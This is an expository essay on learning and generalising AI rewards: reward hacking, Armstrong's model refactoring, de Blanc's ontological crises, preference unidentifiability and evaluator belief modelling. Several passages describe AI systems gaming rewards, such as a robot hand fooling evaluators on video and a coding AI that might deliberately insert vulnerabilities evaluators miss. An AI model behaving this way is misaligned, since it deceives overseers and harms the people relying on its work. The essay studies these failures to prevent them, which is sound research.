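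Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If the policy can be varied slightly in every direction, two such sums will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless one of those exceptions holds. For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only nearly optimal policies. But if the list of policies is finite, some reward always exists that is neither equivalent to the original nor hackable with it.

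This matters for natural refactorings because Armstrong allows them to match the old scores approximately, which permits changes like rounding 1.5 to 1. But the theorem proves only that a reversal exists, and the reversal may be tiny. Suppose two rewards differ by at most 0.01 at every step and the AI discounts the future by 1% a step. Their totals for any policy then differ by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An AI that improves its score under one reward therefore loses at most 2 points under the other, out of a possible 100 if each step is worth up to 1. This bound holds only where the two rewards are close, so it gives some assurance about familiar situations but none about blue cubes.

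Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot and its owner might disagree about a policy that solves climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find that policy. A weaker requirement is easier to prove. Under its own assumptions, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that the repaired reward and the true reward are not hackable on just two policies, the best one according to the repaired reward and a reference policy that engineers already have. Switching from the reference policy to the best one therefore cannot raise one reward while lowering the other.

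### The order of learning

An AI may refine its model many times, so it matters whether a good choice at each step adds up to a good choice overall. For exact refactorings it does. Let q₁ be the map from the second model to the first, and q₂ the map from the third to the second. If R₁ is a refactoring of R and R₂ is a refactoring of R₁, then wherever both maps apply

R₂(e) = R₁(q₂(e)) = R(q₁(q₂(e)))

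and R₂ is a refactoring of R.

Natural refactorings don't always chain together like this. In Armstrong's example of the red cubes and blue eggs, an AI that learns about shape only after encountering the wider world ends up with "count red", while one that goes directly from the training model to the full model finds that "count red" and "count cubes" tie. This difference follows from the refactoring equation.

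On the two-step route, the new objects at first have no counterparts in the training model, so the equation does not fix their scores. But colour is the only feature available, and the only simple rule is "count red", so the AI gives every new red object 1. Then it learns to track shape. A red egg now has a counterpart in the previous model, where it was a red object worth 1. "Count cubes" would give the egg 0, so that rule is not a refactoring of the AI's current reward, and the AI never considers it.

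On the direct route, red eggs and blue cubes have no counterparts at all, so nothing excludes "count cubes".

| Object | Score required by the two-step route | Score required by the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube from training | 1 | 1 |
| Blue egg from training | 0 | 0 |
| Red egg | 1 | none |
| Blue cube | 0 | none |

Armstrong says the direct route has no natural refactoring, by which he must mean that it has no single natural one. "Count red" is simple and accurate whichever route the AI takes. The intermediate step rules out the rival to "count red" without any new evidence about what people want.

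The value that an AI ends up with can therefore depend on which sensor it got first. Suppose a second AI sees only shape in training and receives the same labels. Outside training, it extends its reward as "count cubes", and later it acquires a colour camera. Both AIs now have the same model and learned from the same labels, but one gives a blue cube 0 and the other gives it 1. They differ because each extended its reward to new situations before it gained the second feature. A third AI learns to track both features while still in training, where the two rules agree about every object. It has no reason to choose between them then, and it discovers outside training that the labels support both rules equally.

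The chain can also break if approximate matches are allowed, because small errors can add up even when every step looks fine. If each refactoring may differ from the last by 0.01, the reward may be off by 0.02 after two steps and by a whole point after a hundred, which is the difference between a rube and a blegg.

Armstrong's remedy, always refactoring from the training model, deals with both. It can also reveal ambiguities in features that nobody could observe during training. In one of his examples, the AI learns after training that objects have metal inside them. The training rubes all contained palladium and the training bleggs all contained vanadium, but many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. By comparing the new model with the training model, the AI can tell that its reward might have been about the metal.

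The remedy has drawbacks. The AI has to find out what was inside the training objects, so someone must have kept a few of them or at least know how the factory made them. It also has to revisit questions it had already settled. If a supervisor once told the AI that only colour matters, that answer has to go into the training data, or the next refactoring will make cubes a candidate again. And sometimes a hastier approach gives the right answer. The factory supervisor labelled objects by colour alone, so the AI that saw only colour would have learned what the supervisor wanted, while a more careful one would have had to ask.

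### When neither model refines the other

Everything so far assumes that the new model refines the old one, so that the map q exists. When an AI only adds features, q can discard the new ones. When it replaces features, q may not exist. Suppose the factory swaps its colour camera for a shape sensor when 70% of cubes are red and 30% are blue. The old model contains red and blue objects, and the new model contains cubes and eggs. Since q is a function, it has to send "cube" to a single old environment, and neither "red" nor "blue" is right for every cube.

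One solution is to map the cube to both, with a probability for each, which makes it worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave a method for finding such maps nine years before Armstrong's posts. As a shortcut, de Blanc considered defining an agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which stay the same when its theories change. He rejected this because a reading is only a proxy for what people care about in the world, and the agent may manipulate it.

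His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A matrix Tˣ gives the transition probabilities for each action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. The agent's goal is a utility function U on the old states.

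de Blanc looks for a matrix φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly the same apart from the names, φ should nearly be a relabelling. To find it, he also introduces a matrix φ⁻¹ going from old states to new ones, which despite its name need not be a true inverse.

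A good pair of matrices lets either model simulate the other. To simulate the new model with the old one, we translate a new state into the old model with φ, apply action x there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction, which means φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ. The sensor predictions should also be close, so A₀φ ≈ A₁. de Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He adds up the mismatches for every action and for the sensors, in both directions, and searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total.

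He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

No ordinary function q can respect both the moves and the sensors here. It has to map the new left end to the old left end. Each step right from there has to match a step right in the old cells, so q maps the second new cell to the second old cell, the third to the third, and the fourth to the fourth. But the fourth old cell is the right-hand end, and an agent in the fourth new cell can see that it is not at an end.

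de Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. It found several solutions that no small change would improve, and the best of them was this:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right-hand cell gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, which is what most people would expect.

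The result is less satisfactory if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. That cell was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end, but in the longer corridor these are different cells. In the table, the fourth new cell has a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent stands next to the end, which may or may not be what its designers wanted. The method produces a single answer, and its output doesn't show that the old goal had become ambiguous.

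The method also works poorly for sensor readings that the old model excluded. Suppose the factory AI could always see both colour and shape, but its old model allowed only the readings "red cube" and "blue egg". The new model includes red eggs. The old model gives the reading "red egg" zero probability in every state, so the divergence is infinite for every φ. If we patch the old model by giving each excluded reading the same tiny probability, the divergence becomes finite, but the sensor term is the same whether φ treats red eggs as rubes or as bleggs. The original tie therefore remains unless red eggs respond to the AI's actions more like one than the other.

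de Blanc was open about the limits of his proposal. He called it ad hoc, and said that it is not computationally tractable for large models. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use different time steps, or when they are continuous. He also suggested recasting the problem as one large model in which only some states have utilities and the agent has to generalise to the rest. That is close to what Armstrong later called finding a natural refactoring, and it brings back the question of which generalisation to prefer.

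Armstrong's own replacement for q, the relation that can link many environments to many, applies more widely. He later loosened it to cover cases where one of the models is wrong, as Newton's is at high speeds. He measured the misfit between two models by the smallest total change to their probabilities that would make them agree. For example, if half of all objects are red in the old model, 60% are cubes in the new one, and "red" corresponds to "cube", the misfit is 0.2. But this measure doesn't determine what a reward on one model should become on the other. In his talk slides, Armstrong conceded that the formalism handles changes of environment well but does not integrate features properly, and that transitions between models are not so easy to understand.

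### New inputs and new features

A reader, Koen Holtman, raised the case of the classifier that is trained on black cats and white dogs and then shown a white cat. He thought that encountering strange inputs and revising one's features were only weakly linked problems. His classifier takes 100-by-100-pixel pictures, and its features can describe every such picture from the start. He added that in most machine-learning systems the set of features never changes, because all the learning goes into the parameters that represent Q.

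Armstrong asked in reply why the distinction mattered, since lessons about one situation might apply to the other. Holtman thought it mattered for prevention, but agreed that once a system is in trouble, remedies such as switching it off might be much the same. Armstrong was more interested in what the AI could do for itself without anyone switching it off.

Both have a point about the definitions. *Technical model refinement formalism* lists several kinds of refinement, including "environment extension", in which the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows. A white cat fits this description if E contains only pictures like those in training. If E contains every possible picture, as it does for Holtman, then the classifier's rule already labels the white cat, though wrongly, and there is no new environment and nothing to splinter. To detect splintering, an AI must therefore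 treat its reward as known only where the training data supports it, and must decide how far that support extends. Almost every photograph is new if compared pixel by pixel, so the AI already needs features like "colour of the animal" to count a white cat as new and another black cat as familiar. The choice of features was also the difficulty with simplicity.

Holtman preferred to prevent splintering by defining the reward only in terms of features that every later model will keep, namely the readings of physical sensors and the commands to physical actuators. This is close to the shortcut that de Blanc rejected. Holtman also warned against expecting any measure of uncertainty to catch every bad situation in advance. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree, and that he hoped to automate how an AI navigates such situations.

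## Learning the starting reward from people

Refactoring begins with a reward that gives familiar situations the right scores. In the factory, the supervisor supplies those scores as labels. Most of what people value has no such labels, so engineers infer the reward from what people do, choose or approve of. But people's choices also depend on how well they plan and on what they believe, and an AI that is wrong about either will start from the wrong scores. This can happen even if people's values stay fixed and the AI does nothing to influence their answers.

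### Planners and rewards

Three years before Armstrong wrote about refactoring, he and Mindermann studied how much of a person's reward an AI could learn by watching that person. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an AI that knew the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, could work out R.

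A person's policy alone could not identify their reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Suppose the factory supervisor keeps every rube and throws away every blegg. Here are three explanations, each of which fits perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | How an AI should help |
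|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for keeping a rube or discarding a blegg, 0 otherwise | Keep rubes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for keeping a rube or discarding a blegg, 0 otherwise | Keep bleggs |
| Fixed habit: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |

Watching the supervisor for longer doesn't help us choose between the three explanations. Suppose the manager announces a fine for keeping rubes, and the supervisor starts throwing them away. A rational supervisor minds the fine more than losing the rubes. An anti-rational supervisor would enjoy the fine more than losing the rubes, and does the less enjoyable thing as usual. If the supervisor acts from habit, the habit was always to keep rubes unless there was a fine. We can adjust all three explanations in the same way to fit whatever the supervisor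 does next.

An AI that guesses the wrong reward function can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which says that for every policy the AI might follow, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible. The AI can't rule out that reward function, since every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

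### Why simplicity does not choose correctly

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not count against an anti-rational supervisor who hates rubes, even though that explanation sounds contrived. They measure simplicity by shortest-program length, K.

A program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than any pair behind it. Going the other way, a program that produces the policy can easily produce the fixed-habit pair, by adding "ignore the reward and do this" and a reward of zero. Together these give

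K(habit, 0) ≤ K(policy) + a little ≤ K(p, R) + a little more

for every pair (p, R) that produces the policy, including the true one. So no explanation is much simpler than the habit. The same argument works for a perfectly rational planner whose reward is 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does.

The shortest description of the habit may well run a realistic model of human planning on a realistic human reward and label the output "habit", rather than list a vast number of situations and responses. An AI that looks for the simplest explanation may therefore become very good at predicting the supervisor. But it can't tell whether the quantity R inside its predictive model is something the supervisor wants, something the supervisor avoids, or just part of a calculation.

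Reversing the reward also adds almost nothing to the length of the program. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Here −p is the planner that flips the sign of a reward and then does what p would do. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes a person's reward from its exact opposite.

How much "a little" is depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or flipping a sign, are short. The objection has some force in principle, but designing a language that favors the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

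They prove that some wrong explanations are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the true one is much more complex. Their evidence is mostly psychological. For example, people offer different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of what someone wants has to specify how much of each offer was bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If what counts as a bias depends on who is judging, an account of a person's biases contains information about the judge that the person's behaviour doesn't supply. But even if the conjecture is false and the true explanation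 is as simple as the wrong ones, simplicity gives no reason to choose it over them.

### How modest assumptions help

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. The theorem applies to people as much as to an AI, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The researchers call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

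Some very weak assumptions rule out many explanations of people's behavior. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can exclude the anti-rational supervisor. If people care about something, we can also exclude the supervisor with zero reward. These two assumptions still allow a perfectly rational supervisor who wants to do exactly what they do. On that theory, a chess player who always loses to the same trap wants to lose to it, and a helpful AI would set it. Excluding that theory takes an assumption about mistakes, for instance that when people say "oops" they did not want what just happened. None of these assumptions is very controversial, but they still leave many ways of dividing a choice into preference and bias.

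A much stronger assumption is that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. The difference in reward between any two options then follows from how often people choose each one, but every regular mistake counts as a preference. Suppose someone files their tax return late nine years out of ten, always regrets it, and pays a penalty. An AI using this assumption would infer that the person prefers filing late by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units of reward. Fifty more years of late returns would make the AI more confident of this. Armstrong and Mindermann want an assumption somewhere between this one and simplicity alone. They see promise in one attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and then adapts it to a person's systematic errors.

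The problem is milder for the labels in Armstrong's factory, because the supervisor is answering a question and the instructions can state what each answer means, which they could not do for a lifetime of choices. Labelling is still a kind of behaviour, though, so an AI that learns from labels has to assume that the supervisor gives a 1 to objects that are wanted, rather than to objects that need attention or are due for destruction. If the AI got the sign wrong, refactoring could not correct it, because R and −R disagree about every object with a non-zero score and so have no refactorings in common.

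### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if we knew exactly how a person plans, some uncertainty about their reward would remain, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues catalogue the changes to a reward that don't affect behaviour.

One of them is potential shaping, the bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. To see why the bonuses cancel over a route, add them up over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, and discount the second:

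[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state's term cancels. On any route, the terms for all the states between the first and last cancel, and the last term shrinks towards zero as the route gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because they all start from s₀. The cancellation does not depend on how the environment works.

This is almost the reverse of the invariance of refactorings. Two rewards have the same refactorings if they agree about each familiar situation taken separately, but the same behaviour need not be optimal under both everywhere. With a shaped reward and the original, the same behaviour is always optimal under both. But if the situations are single steps, the two rewards usually disagree about many of them, and in that case they have no refactorings in common.

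Other changes preserve behaviour only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a delivery robot calls a lift, and one of two lifts comes. The true reward is 1 whichever lift comes, written (1, 1), but an AI learns the reward (2, 0). Taking the stairs is worth 1.5 under both rewards.

| Option | Each lift equally likely | First lift comes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, true reward (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
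| Lift, learned reward (2, 0) | 1 | 0.9·2 + 0.1·0 = 1.8 |
| Stairs | 1.5 | 1.5 |

While the odds are 50:50, the two rewards give the lift the same average, and the robot correctly takes the stairs. If a repair changes the odds to 90:10, the robot starts taking the lift and loses 0.5 each time, even though the lifts, the stairs and the owner's wishes are otherwise the same. Skalse and colleagues call a change like the one from (1, 1) to (2, 0) S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the average the same. The earlier rewards of 101 and −99 were a more extreme example.

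This sort of ambiguity does go away with more varied data. If the two lifts are worth a and b, and the AI learns that calling the lift is worth 1 on average under both sets of odds, then

0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.9a + 0.1b = 1

and the only solution is a = b = 1. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast their own problem with this one. Watching people in many different environments can separate (1, 1) from (2, 0), but it can't separate a rational person from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward.

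How much the AI can learn about the reward also depends on the form of the data. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations by a noisily rational expert cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping or redistribution. Comparisons between short clips of behaviour can determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided that people's choices are noisy in the way the AI assumes and it has unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips.

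Learning a reward from people's comparisons works only because people make mistakes. Under the standard model of noise, a person who prefers one clip by 1 unit of reward picks it 73% of the time, and a person who prefers it by 2 units picks it 88% of the time, so we can infer the strength of the preference from the error rate. If someone never makes a mistake, we may learn only the order of the clips, which is sometimes too little to act on. For example, knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C doesn't tell us whether to choose B or an even chance of A or C.

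The weak point in these results is the assumption that people's errors are random noise around a correct view of each clip. Sometimes everyone who watches a clip is wrong about it in the same way.

### When people are wrong about what the AI did

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes praised it when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating such praise as feedback on what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, the praise is good evidence that grasping is valuable, but no evidence that putting the hand in front of the ball is.

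They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, each of which has a fixed reward per unit. Let λᵢ be how much of feature i was really present, εᵢ how much the person believed was present, and wᵢ what the feature is worth to them. Then

true score = Σ λᵢwᵢ and feedback = Σ εᵢwᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the features. If the AI knows the person's beliefs ε, it can look for the weights w that explain the feedback and then apply those weights to what really happened.

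In their simplest example, an AI writes stories for a child called Alice. It knows that children care about four features, but not how much Alice cares about each. Alice reads four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

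Subtracting twice story 2's score from story 4's score leaves the value of one unit of non-linear telling, which is 4 − 2 = 2. Moral lessons are then worth −1, scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. These four scores are enough for the AI to predict Alice's opinion of any story made from these features. It would not need story 3 if it already knew that scariness and moral lessons always have opposite values for children.

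In the next example, an AI writes code, and the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability is worth −10. One block of code is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice, so it gets a 2 when it deserves −8. If the evaluator never notices vulnerabilities, the feedback would be the same even if a vulnerability were worth +10. The AI might then start adding them deliberately.

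An AI that assumes the evaluator saw everything does no better. It can work out from the other blocks that validity alone is worth 2. The block with the vulnerability also got a 2, so the AI concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter.

In a second block with the same features, the evaluator does spot the vulnerability and gives a score of −8. An AI that knows what the evaluator believed each time can compare this with the first score of 2 and find that a vulnerability lowers the score by 10. It can then correct the first block's score to −8, even though the evaluator still thinks that block is safe. An AI that ignores beliefs sees two equivalent blocks with scores of 2 and −8. A least-squares fit gives both −3, which halves the penalty for a vulnerability.

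Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears exactly when any change to the weights that would not affect the person's feedback would also not affect the true score of anything the AI could do. They call a model of the person's beliefs complete when this holds. It holds, for example, if the true features of each possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the person believed were present in the examples. So the person does not have to judge every case correctly, but they do have to notice each kind of fault at least some of the time, and the AI has to know when they did.

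A person's picture of the situation can also be accurate but too coarse. In another of their examples, a hand and a button each occupy one cell of a two-by-two grid, and the owner wants the hand to press the button. The evaluator watches from below, sees only left and right, and considers the possible vertical positions equally likely. An AI could add a point to the reward for pressing in one arrangement and subtract a point for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. The evaluator can't tell the two arrangements apart, so the changes cancel and the feedback stays the same. This resembles the lifts, except that the averaging happens in the evaluator's head. The AI can reject the altered reward if it knows that only pressing can earn reward and that the evaluator doesn't care which way up the grid is. Lang and Forré prove that this knowledge leaves no ambiguity.

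Refactoring does not correct for the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. If the evaluator's old category "valid code" is worth 2 and includes the vulnerable block, a refactoring must still give that block a 2 in a better model of the world, even though the AI can now detect the vulnerability.

Nobody can write down all the features that a real person uses, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. An AI can use a substitute model of the person's beliefs if the substitute covers the real model, meaning that it can represent every combination of true scores and feedback that the real one could. If the substitute is also complete, any weights that reproduce the feedback will give the true scores. But a richer substitute has at least as much ambiguity as the original, so it may need more feedback or more prior knowledge.

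They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model's internal representations. One version of the model would represent what really happened. Another would imitate the evaluator's understanding, perhaps because it was told to think like a typical evaluator, or because it is an earlier, less capable copy. Engineers would use the evaluator's feedback to fit a linear scoring rule to the second version's representations, then apply the same rule to the first version's.

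Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part of the proposal, and the paper is theoretical and does not test it. An instruction might change what the model writes without changing how it represents the code internally. If the model still represented the vulnerability that the evaluator missed, it would attribute the evaluator's praise to the vulnerability, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

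### When means are mistaken for ends

Even a person who sees everything correctly can mislead an AI by thinking ahead. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them more, an assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even slightly confusing what a person wants for its own sake with what they want as a means can lead to the worst possible outcome.

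The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. It can try to move to a preparation state, where the reward is −1 per step, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. Once there, it can stay for any number of steps or move straight to a third state, where the reward is M, after which it returns to waiting.

If ε = 1/98 and M = 101, a full cycle averages 98 steps of waiting, one of preparation and one of payoff. It earns 101 − 1 = 100 points in 100 steps, or 1 point per step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to reach preparation and stay there, earning −1 per step.

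To see what happens when means and ends get mixed up, we need the value of each state, which includes the rewards that a good policy will collect afterwards. We set the value of waiting at 0. An agent at the payoff is about to get 101 points in a step that would earn 1 on average, so the value of the payoff state is 100. An agent in preparation is about to get −1 + 101 = 100 points in two steps that would earn 2 on average, so the value of preparation is 98. Preparation is unpleasant, but someone who thinks ahead would be nearly as pleased to be there as at the payoff.

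Now suppose that the AI learns a reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 98 | 1.97 |
| Payoff | 101 | 100 | 100.97 |

Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns 1.97 + 100.97 = 102.94 points in 100 steps, or about 1.03 per step. Staying in preparation earns 1.97 per step. So the agent goes to preparation and stays there, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Any mixture with more than about 2% value leads to this policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that any proportion of value, however small, leads to the worst policy if the payoff is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

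This error could easily go unnoticed. In the table, the learned reward is off by less than 3 points in every state, on a scale of over 100, and the payoff still has by far the highest reward. If the preparation stage always ended after one step in training, the agent would go through the full cycle as it should, and the fault would appear only in an environment where the agent could stay in preparation.

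Marklund and colleagues also explain how a standard method of learning from comparisons could produce such a reward. The method assumes that people compare two clips by adding up the rewards shown in each. But people also prefer clips that end with the agent in a good position. Suppose each clip shows a single step from the same starting state. People then choose based on the difference in value between the two end states, and the AI treats this as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward is exactly the value function, apart from an added constant. In the example, the AI would learn a reward of 98 for preparation and 100 for the payoff. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value. More data only makes the AI's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

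Mistaking value for reward is different from potential shaping, a common way to give a learner extra points for progress. Shaping does no harm because it takes the points back when the learner returns to where it started. Ignoring discounting, if we shape the true reward using the values above, the agent gains 98 on reaching preparation and another 2 on reaching the payoff, then loses 100 on going back to waiting. If it stays in preparation, it gets nothing extra and still loses 1 per step. An AI that has mistaken value for reward gives the agent the bonus again at every step the agent stays in preparation.

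The theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can easily stay in some valuable but unrewarding state. They define mixing as a weighted average of true reward and value, which they think is probably too strict a definition for real learned rewards.

Marklund and colleagues do point to one real case that looks similar. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going on. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who compulsively wash their hands. Human therapists start by asking a patient to resist for a minute, and build up from there. An AI that learned to value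 the one-minute successes for themselves might keep producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient stops coming. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the AI might then pursue another intermediate goal, which would need its own fix.

Refactoring can cope with a means mistaken for an end if the two always occur together in the familiar situations, but not if they occur separately. If the factory supervisor valued red only as a sign of palladium, an AI that compares refactorings would notice the ambiguity when it met a rube that contains vanadium. In the three-state example, preparation and payoff happen at different times and get separate scores. The AI has already learned 1.97 for preparation, where the right score is −1, and every exact refactoring of that reward would keep the 1.97.

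## Caution and questions when refactorings disagree

Armstrong wanted an AI to notice when several natural refactorings disagree, and then to act conservatively or ask someone, because he did not expect it to pick the right one every time. Researchers had already designed cautious AIs, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions instead of the single best one. Armstrong complained that engineers had no good way to decide how cautious to make them. Splintering would give engineers a way, since the AI would act normally while its refactorings agree, cautiously when they disagree, and very cautiously when they disagree a lot.

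### Choosing by the worst score

To be cautious, an AI can judge each option by the lowest score any refactoring gives it, as the pessimistic AI in the factory did when it kept to making rubes.

In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) planned a test in which such caution might help. An agent that can't move learns to use a laser to push black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view, where another agent collects them. Engineers then let it walk around but teach it nothing more about its reward. One extension of the reward requires it to go back to its post and carry on. Another requires only that a black cube move down and to the right in its view, which it can achieve by turning its head. Going back scores well under both extensions, while turning its head scores well under only one, so an agent that judged each action by its lowest score would go back, but it would then gain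 nothing from being able to walk.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already tried worst-case choice on a simulated robot. Its designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward with maps of dirt, grass and targets in mind, and forgets that there might be lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive straight through the lava. Their robot instead treats her reward as evidence about what she wants, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the maps they have in mind:

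P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote, one for each feature, and w is a guess at the weights she really wants. φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot encounters on average when it follows w̃ on the training maps, and β is how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot can use Bayes' rule to work out a probability for each possible w.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the weight on lava drops out of w·φ̃. Alice's reward is therefore no evidence about lava. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, the robot ends up with the same range of possible lava weights it started with. It then samples some sets of weights and takes the route whose worst-case reward across those samples is highest. If any of the samples makes lava terrible, the robot drives round it.

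The test maps were about 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could detect each kind of terrain, including lava. Another version resembled the factory, with two sensors that agreed about every square in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as a list of 50 numbers. Overall, it entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's reward literally. Both did much worse when Alice's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their robot avoids anything new, so it would avoid even something good, such as a giant pot of gold.

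An AI can get different results if it looks for the worst case separately at each step instead of once for a whole plan. Suppose it plans to make a red, furred, dark cube and a blue, smooth, glowing egg. The weights in the refactorings a·red + b·smooth + c·cube + d·dark sum to 1. The cube has every rube property except smoothness, so it scores 1 − b. The egg has only smoothness, so it scores b. Together they always score 1. But an AI that judges them separately can assume that only smoothness matters when it evaluates the cube, and that smoothness is worthless when it evaluates the egg. If the weights can't be negative, its worst-case total for the pair is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this step-by-step method much more robust. They think this is because a single sampled reward rarely contains the worst case for every kind of terrain.

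The choice of zero also matters. Measured in the usual way, an ordinary rube has a worst score of 1 and the furred cube has a worst score of 0. If we instead measure each object by how much it beats the furred cube, the furred cube gets 0 and the rube gets 1 − (1 − b) = b, which is also 0 in the worst case. The AI then has no reason to prefer the rube. Comparing everything with a familiar object avoids this problem, because all the refactorings agree about what that object is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise got their best results when they compared each route with the average features from training.

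### How bad the worst case can be

The furred cube's worst score of 0 came from assuming that no weight is negative. Other limits give other answers, although every rule below fits the training labels perfectly:

| Limits on each weight | Worst score of a red, furred, dark cube | Compared with a blegg, worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No lower limit | Worse |
| Between −2 and 2 | −1 | Worse |
| At least 0 | 0 | Equal |
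| At least 0.1 | 0.3 | Better |

With no limits, b can be as large as we like, so any plan that might produce one furred cube looks infinitely bad. If every plan carries some risk of producing one, the AI can't rank its plans at all. With limits of −2 and 2, it would replace furred cubes with bleggs if it could, and with a minimum of 0.1, it would replace bleggs with furred cubes. We can't tell from the supervisor's labels which limits are right, so the people who build the AI have to choose them.

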